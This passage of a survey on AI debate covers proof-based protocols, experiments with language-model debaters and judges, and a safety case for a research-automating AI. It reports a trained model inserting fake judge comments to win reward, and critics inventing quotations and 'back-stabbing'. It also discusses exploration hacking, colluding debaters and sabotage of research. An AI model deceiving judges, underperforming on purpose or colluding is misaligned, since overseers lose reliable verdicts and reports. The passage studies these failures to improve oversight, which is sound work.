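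Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But their human debaters also argued about physics questions, where the honest debater had no such way to expose obfuscated arguments. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues from it as though it were true. She doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which they are.

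The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

They conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This holds if the argument is short enough, or if it is robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate relies on arguments that are short enough for the debaters to write out in full, while prover-estimator debate relies on arguments that are robust.

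### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down every step of her argument. Bob reads it and names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage, because Bob can find her error by checking the steps one at a time, which takes about as much work as writing them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in an argument of T steps, an honest debater wins in time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. In their example, a model drafts a long legal contract and a human rater reads only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

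People disagree about many steps, so another version of the protocol treats human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She must state how likely a human is to agree with her about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes this figure, the organisers ask several raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate.

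This version also assumes that when the probabilities of human answers shift slightly, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times as much. The number of judgements grows with K². When the conclusion depends heavily on every step, K can be as large as T, and the saving disappears. Even when the number of judgements does not grow with T, it can be very large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol, which are not meant as practical advice, would have the judge collect millions of human answers about the disputed step.

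The bigger drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debater has to write everything down. The debate about primes can cover a million numbers in twenty rounds because Alice never lists them all, but in doubly-efficient debate she would have to. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover questions that an AI system can answer if any argument people could check would be too long to produce.

### Estimating where the flaw is

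*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow one branch, but no longer requires Bob to point to the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. A human judges the last subclaim. Alice earns a reward whenever she correctly predicts the direction of the difference between Bob's successive estimates, or between his last estimate and the human verdict. The reward depends on the size of the difference.

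Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 necessary steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob has a 1% chance of guessing the false step. Under the new rules, he can say that the claim is false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent if exactly one step is false. Alice then has to pick a step where he is wrong, but the step she picks is almost certainly true. In that case, his estimate was off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

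The same reply also works against an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can say that one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows that he is wrong, but she too can expose an error of only one percentage point on any step. The protocol cannot distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

An honest prover therefore needs an argument that does not depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

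probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

With 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that Alice claims that most of 90 studies found a drug effective, and 60 of them did. To deny this, Bob must hold that at least 15 of the 60 are flawed, so he must put the average chance that one of the 60 is flawed at 25% or more. Alice can then pick a study where his error is at least that large, so ρ is 4.

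The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of rounds and q the number of subclaims in each:

- **An honest prover can win.** If she can answer every subclaim and her breakdown is stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful the estimator is.
- **A dishonest prover gains little on average.** For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps her average reward to at most her chance of being right divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. This holds even if her argument is unstable and nobody can solve its subclaims.

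An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful, but it should not let a false claim win on average. The estimator may need much more computation than the prover, because the bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 2 × 10^81 for 90. The example of the 90 studies therefore illustrates stability, but the theorem does not make a breakdown into that many subclaims practical.

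A second theorem covers equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives his best response. In any such equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if the conditions on her arguments fail for at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each condition to hold on all but about two questions in a million.

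The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because the preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three of the authors corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The honest arguments that she and Christiano could not distinguish from obfuscated ones were long and depended on nearly every step, and the protocol still can't accept such arguments.

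### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee from a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has more than a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice instead said that 50 papers supported it, a single error would be enough to overturn the claim, but Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. In that case he can object that her case is too sensitive, and she loses.

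For more complicated ways of combining evidence, Bob gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ of at least zero, so that the weights in any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. He minimizes the total weight, ρ, and picks one subclaim at random, choosing each with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the false subclaims are enough to overturn the conclusion, he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice.

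If this happens in each of d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per round, ρ = 4 and five rounds, that bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would catch the false claim 95% of the time, although the full argument would have about 9.5 billion final claims. There is no such advantage when every step of an argument matters. A proof with 1,024 necessary steps takes ten halvings, each with ρ = 2, so Bob's chance of finding a single error is again 1 in 1,024, the same as if he picked a step at random.

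Li and colleagues prove this for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee only on average. They also describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice if she has a correct and suitably robust argument, because she then wins whatever Bob does. It is true for Bob only in a looser sense, because if he knew which paper was bogus, he would do better to pick it than to sample. But with enough repetitions, sampling defeats a false claim almost every time, whatever Alice does.

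Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgements and has no information about how people reach them. Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ judgements to check an argument whose sensitivity is ρ in each of d rounds, assuming that each final claim concerns a different question. Future protocols would therefore have to use known structure in human judgement, or leave highly sensitive arguments to another method. The researchers suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

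### Judges with predictable mistakes

All these theorems take the judge's answers as the standard of truth. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They also worry about debates that the judge can't follow, such as one about a proof thousands of pages long in a field she has never studied. They reply that she may need to check only one inference, and can sometimes do so without knowing what the words mean. If both debaters agree that every zib is a dax and that this object is a zib, she can see that it is a dax. Only experiments can show whether people do this reliably enough.

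Judges' systematic mistakes matter more than their random ones, which should average out over many training debates. A dishonest debater can win by exploiting a single systematic mistake, even if the judge is right about everything else. If judges always accept a certain bad statistical test, a dishonest prover can arrange her argument so that its only false steps depend on that test. If they always reject a sound test, a dishonest challenger can steer a true argument towards a step that uses it.

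The random judge in doubly-efficient debate doesn't correct for mistaken human judgments. If 75% of people wrongly believe that a study is flawed, the protocol rewards the debater Alice for saying 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human answers are wrong on some questions.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on questions with known answers and letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to misjudge. But judges who do well in mathematics may do badly where nobody can check the answer, and a block only helps against biases that somebody has noticed. Because human time is expensive, a model would imitate the judge in most training debates. That model could make its own errors, or deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the debaters.

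A correct verdict may not be enough either, because debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them (Holland, Zhu and Xue, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Training will not necessarily lead to honesty just because honesty is an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, because neither lies any more, forget how to expose lies. One of them then starts lying and wins for a while. Training against a mix of older opponents may prevent this, but is not guaranteed to.

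The theorem for prover-estimator debate shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs the estimator step by step by comparing its estimates with the true answers, which nobody would have during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers could at least detect failure, because the prover's average reward would stay below a known threshold. But with ρ = 4 and five rounds, the threshold is about 1/4,096, and measuring a difference that small would take a great many debates.

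A debater could also hold back on purpose, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. The model avoids trying some high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The debater accepts a lower reward in order to conceal something from its developers.

Developers could look for such behaviour by freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward then fell only slightly, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. They list several other ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap.

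### Debaters that cooperate

A zero-sum reward should discourage cooperation, since no deal can raise both debaters' rewards. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but this would let them collude by telling consistent lies. They also argue that playing many debates doesn't change the incentives, because a debater does at least as well by treating each one separately.

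The argument assumes that the debaters care only about winning. Two copies of one model might share some other aim and sacrifice reward to pursue it. A debater might also hack the software so that both copies always win, which would end the zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues reply that the other debater could win by reporting the attempt, but this works only if that debater still wants to win under the original rules.

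Collusion may also be hard to detect from a transcript. In strategic argumentation, a player can lose on purpose by choosing the wrong one of two reasonable replies. Similarly, Bob could challenge a true subclaim when he knows that another is false. The protocol of Li and colleagues seems less vulnerable to this because Bob's sampling rule depends only on Alice's stated answers and how they support her conclusion. Ordinary software that the developers trust could therefore, in principle, choose for him.

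### A safety case based on debate

Developers write a *safety case* to show, step by step and with evidence, why people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The system runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

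The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debates about the system's answers and actions continue and the developers keep training it on the results.
4. The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

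"Honest" here means giving correct answers, whatever the system believes. To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, which may fail if arguments are obfuscated. They also need to show that the process is mostly right, which may fail if the judge makes systematic errors.

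The fourth claim limits the sketch to settings where it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm. A dishonest system could save its few errors for the occasions when they do the most damage, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. The paper that the system returns could do more damage than a single action, so it must also pass several separate debates before anyone uses it.

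Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases have tended to justify a system after its developers have built it. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because it covers both training and continued monitoring, but it contains little about hazards other than a dishonest system.

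### Parallels with formal argumentation

The results on formal argumentation also give conditions under which honesty wins. These conditions apply to different games, so they are only analogous to the premises of AI debate.

Sakama proved that an honest player wins if she knows everything her opponent knows and more. AI debate can't give the honest side this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which side it is. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be equally strong, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute. Sakama's theorem also doesn't account for how hard it can be to find an argument. Everyone in the debate about RSA-2048 knows the number, and its factors follow from it. A player who could instantly see everything that follows from what she knows would state the factors. The work on strategic argumentation is closer to AI debate in this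 respect, because it treats finding a good move as a hard problem.

Rahwan and colleagues' condition for strategy-proofness is that no player has an argument that undermines her own case. An honest debater will often fail to meet this condition, because the correct answer to a hard question usually has some evidence against it. A debater who wants to win has a reason not to mention that evidence, so AI debate relies on the opponent to raise it. If the debaters are copies of one model with access to the same information, each probably has most of the evidence the other could hide. But if one has private information, the judge may never hear about it.

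Even an honest prover with nothing damaging to hide may do better to leave out a correct argument. If she can support her claim with either a stable breakdown or a long proof in which every step matters, prover-estimator debate rewards her for using the stable breakdown. If she used a proof with a hundred steps, a dishonest estimator could cast a little doubt on each step, and she could not show that any single estimate was off by more than one percentage point.

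## Experiments with debating language models

The theorems about AI debate concern debaters who play almost perfectly and judges whose answers count as the truth. Experiments use existing language models and fallible judges to find out how often the correct side wins. In the most common design, experimenters take a question with a known answer, assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, and ask a judge to choose. The judge's accuracy therefore equals the honest debater's win rate.

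Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The judge may be able to question the consultant, but no opponent argues back. Some researchers also measure how well judges do without any help.

### People judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people chose the right answer more often after reading a debate than before it. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate, and chose again. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which took three turns each, with at most 100 words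 per turn. They had no secret document, so their only advantage over the judges was that they knew more.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed tends to prefer the false statement. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

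Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who talked to a consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the change after debate was statistically significant.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest. They correspond to about 53 of 92 judges being correct after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, a gap that chance could easily produce. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but letting judges talk to each other after reading the debate added nothing.

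Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Their judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. The judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% to 70.1% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy.

### What the dishonest debater does

In these experiments, a debater counts as dishonest if the experimenters gave it the wrong answer to defend. It may then state things it represents internally as false, leave out facts that hurt its case, misquote a source or play down facts it can't deny. The judge's accuracy doesn't show which of these the debater did. A debater given the correct answer counts as honest even if it supports that answer with a false claim.

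*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small experiment set on invented continents, and one round shows how mixed dishonest tactics can be. Two copies of a Llama model debated whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state compared with its rival. Both could read a description of the continent, but the judge could not. The honest debater pointed out that the state's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, and that the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepted both facts, but most of its case interpreted them unfavourably. It called the first misleading and the second a temporary setback, and argued that iron was inferior to bronze.

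Models trained to be truthful may not defend a false answer unless they are required to. Carro and colleagues made each debater keep to a broad position, true or false, because they expected that the two might otherwise converge on the same view in different words. Experiments of this kind test how well a model can argue for a falsehood when told to, but not whether it would choose to.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) separates what a debater believes from the side it has to take by comparing models arguing for and against their own prior views on subjective questions. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, although their arguments against their beliefs were rated higher for quality. A model that sincerely believed a wrong answer would have the same persuasive advantage. Because the questions have no agreed right answer, the study can't show whether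 sincerity helps a judge find the truth.

### Language models as judges

Judging by people is slow and expensive, so most training debates would need a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models that were weaker than the debaters:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
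| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate and had many chances to be misled. The human judges knew far fewer of the answers beforehand, so the contrast in the paper's title is less clear than it sounds.

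Carro and colleagues also instructed some of the models to hold a false general belief, to make them more like mistaken people. Debate then reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps to the false belief may simply be following the instruction, so these figures are weaker evidence of how easily debate can correct a real mistake. Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges that played people with particular backgrounds. With debate, those judges reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than the human judges.

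*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate without assigned sides. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in grids. A critic, which is another copy of the model, says whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. A weaker judge, which has all the evidence but less skill, reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the corresponding consultancy setup, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so it never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

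| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | grid puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | grid puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Scores are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This measure can exaggerate the benefit of debate. When half of all solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 50 if it accepts half of them and about 40 if it accepts nine in ten, although it is right half the time in both cases.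 Consultancy tends to make judges accept too many solutions, so a critic could raise the score just by making them accept fewer. That can't fully explain the gains, because the judges in the three successful pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions while rejecting about as many correct ones as before.

To explain why debate failed in the other two pairings, Elasky and colleagues propose that it helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In both failures, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge reported the critic's objections without verifying them. In a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they emphasize the judge's own ability, which has to be above a certain threshold. An earlier null result by Elasky and Nakasako, who used smaller models such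 as GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as the judge, fits either explanation. Neither can be ruled out, because there are so few pairings and a more capable judge is also more likely to check the critic's objections.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Much of the theory of AI debate depends on later turns, which narrow a dispute to one step the judge can check. In these experiments the debaters made two rounds of speeches about the whole solution, so the result doesn't show what debate could achieve if the later turns did narrow the dispute.

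### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and a model that has debated before a judge thousands of times in training may behave very differently from one that has only received instructions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. In the comparison condition, the model, here called Alice, wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate condition, a copy called Bob then criticised the solution, and Bob received whatever share of the reward Alice did not.

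Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she did not develop this behaviour, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. The gain of two points is small, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice. Developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

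Training improved Alice's answers but did not make Bob honest. He was rewarded only for getting her solution rejected, even when it was correct. Early in training he often conceded that she was right, but by the end he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he learned to ignore that instruction. Against the normal judge, he mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled about the problem's wording.

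Alice's opponent bluffed more boldly when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. These bluffs carried little risk, because Alice had no turn in which to answer and the judge was easily swayed. When the researchers gave Alice a rebuttal, the judge became more reliable and her accuracy rose nearly to the level she had reached under the stronger judge. She also began to use capital letters and make accusations of her own.

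In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) describe one protocol in which the critic speaks twice. The critic learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then declare in its final turn that it was wrong. They call this a "back-stab". A test for contradictions between a speaker's own statements would catch it, but it worked on the judge, a small Llama model, which rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

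The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising, and ended between the level it reached with consultancy as the reward and the level it reached with the true answers as the reward. The judge rejected most correct solutions as well as most incorrect ones, but correct solutions apparently still had a better chance of being accepted. Wells and colleagues caution that they show one run of each protocol and had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. With a stronger judge, the protocols no longer differed clearly.

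Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without limits on the players, training will by default teach the critic to exploit the judge. In their early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less restored balance to the debates, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, used a substitute for training that needs less compute, in which a model writes several responses and submits the one most likely to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that adding a critic in this setup improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

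To test whether Bob could learn to tell the judge the truth, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded him whenever the judge reached the right verdict. He made slow progress. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to do it accurately, so he could recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it. This counts against the hope that pointing out a flaw is easy once a debater can find it.

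In another test, Alice was prompted to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes with a remark that revealed her intention, but she soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Defending a falsehood was harder than finding the right answer, as the theory predicts. However, prompting is a weak way to produce bad behaviour, and testing models that have *learned* to mislead is left for later work.

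### Earlier experiments with hidden stories

In early research on debate, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue about hard questions on long texts, in debates of one or two turns, and found that the debates didn't significantly improve the judges' answers. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. When skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did, judges answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer.

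Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained the first strong results with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. After three rounds of debate, with the transcript limited to 900 words, the judge chose between two answers to a question about the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
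|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

The last figure for people comes from other research and is probably a little low for these questions. Even so, people who read only the debate did nearly as well as people who read the story. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. When they were wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

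### Whether persuasion favours the truth

Khan and colleagues also asked whether the honest side gains more from skill than the dishonest side does. They made debaters more persuasive by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and present the one that another model thought the judge would like best. Then they held a tournament and rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, separately for correct and incorrect answers. On this scale, a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability

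1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Debaters rated higher when they had the correct answer, and the lead grew as they became more persuasive overall. The judge's accuracy grew with it.

In consultancy, by contrast, the consultants misled the judge more often as they became more persuasive, because the ones defending wrong answers improved most. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback start out good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so they have more room to improve at the latter. The same training may partly explain the honest side's lead in debate. But if it were the only cause, that lead should have shrunk as debaters became more persuasive, as it did in consultancy.

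The contrast between debate and consultancy may be partly due to the judge. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time, whichever answer it defended. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore used a judge with better-calibrated confidence. They trained a small open model to debate about hidden texts until it won 67% of its debates against the average debater in their sample. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved, but it did not clearly rise with training under any other protocol. The trained debaters used more evidence from the text, while trained consultants repeated themselves more.

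Outside reading comprehension, the effect is much smaller. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. Arguing for the correct answer was often easier, but stronger debaters made the judge only marginally more accurate. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the study, when debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

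The most likely reason is that debaters can give any judge useful information from a text she can't see. An honest debater who finds the decisive sentence only has to quote it. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the information but needs help with the reasoning, and she must assess that help with the same limited skill. Elasky and colleagues make a similar point about the older experiments, where the benefit shrank once judges could see the passage.

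The newer experiments don't settle whether the honest side's lead grows with skill. In the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge stayed about as reliable as before with debate but became less reliable without it. In the training runs by Wells and colleagues, the judge became less reliable. The critics in both experiments could attack correct solutions, and they spoke last. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the two sides spoke simultaneously and had equal space.

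A widening gap in ability between debaters and judge is a separate problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games, using models of many different strengths. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters try to win, but warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

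### Quotations and fact checks

Khan and colleagues protected their judges from invented evidence with software that marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. They told the judges to trust only verified quotations. They consider their results limited to settings with such a tool. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

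The tool prevents one form of dishonesty but does not prevent concealment. A debater can still quote a sentence accurately and omit the next sentence, even when it reverses the meaning of the first. The opponent then has to supply the missing sentence, which may be why the honest side's poor choices of quotation caused so many of the judges' mistakes.

A judge who can check only a few claims may do worse than one who can check none. In the experiment with the invented continents, the judge could put a limited number of questions to another model, which had the description and answered whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. There were 106 debate questions, with three debates on each. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

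| Claims the judge could check | Llama 70B as judge | Llama 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

When the larger judge erred, it was usually because the checking model had given it a wrong answer. In one case, the judge queried the checking model on whether the description stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the correct answer was that the description didn't address the point. The checking model answered no, and the judge counted this against the honest debater. A better checking model would prevent such errors.

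The smaller judge more often checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. Once the claim was confirmed, the judge trusted that debater's other claims. This can happen even when the checker works correctly, and a dishonest debater who knew about it could scatter easily confirmed facts through a false argument. Verified quotations could have the same effect on a careless judge.

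Even with no checks, the larger judge chose correctly in 98% of debates, although it had no information about the continents. This may be due as much to the debaters' weakness at arguing for wrong answers as to any strength of debate, since they were all Llama models with no training in deception. The result with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates.

### A wrong voice in a group discussion

Researchers also use "debate" for discussions in which several models compare answers and then vote, without a separate judge. These discussions can go wrong even when no model is dishonest. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models frequently gave up correct answers after reading other models' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The models tended to agree with a flawed argument rather than challenge it.

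*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares discussion with a simple vote among three models. Discussion improved accuracy by about one percentage point for two families of models, but whether it helped a third was unclear. In every case, it increased the share of questions on which all three models agreed on a wrong answer. A person who treats agreement as a sign of truth would therefore gain more confidence from such a discussion than the small improvement in accuracy justifies.

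In a study by Carro and colleagues, each person read a debate and then talked to two models, one assigned the true statement and the other the false one. People were right 54.3% of the time before the conversation and 57.1% after it, a change that could be due to chance. The dishonest model did not visibly reduce accuracy, but an honest model was always there to answer it.

They also built panels of model judges, telling some to believe the truth and others to believe a falsehood. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the correct view gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong view corrected it in only 17.7%. In panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 27.8%. Carro and colleagues suggest that, among identical models, falsehoods may be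 more persuasive than the truth. An equally good explanation, which they also consider, is that the models given false beliefs held on to them more firmly. Either way, mixing different models seems safer.

### Scoring debates with argumentation frameworks

An argumentation framework could in principle replace the judge's overall impression with a calculation. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the arguments from a debate, record which ones attack or support which, and give each an initial strength based on its plausibility. A formula then adjusts these strengths, which are numbers used in place of the labels in, out and undecided.

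*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses one such formula, called QuAD, to test whether language models rank arguments in the same order as the formula does. The debates come from an online debating site and the play *Twelve Angry Men*, and every argument starts at 0.5. Under QuAD, an attacker of strength s multiplies its target's strength by 1 − s. In the burglary trial, the night train stays at 0.5, the alibi falls to 0.25, and the charge ends at 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the prosecutor conceals the train, the alibi stays at 0.5 and the charge falls to 0.25, so concealment distorts the strengths much as it distorts the labels. Because every argument starts at 0.5, an invented argument begins with the same strength as a true one.

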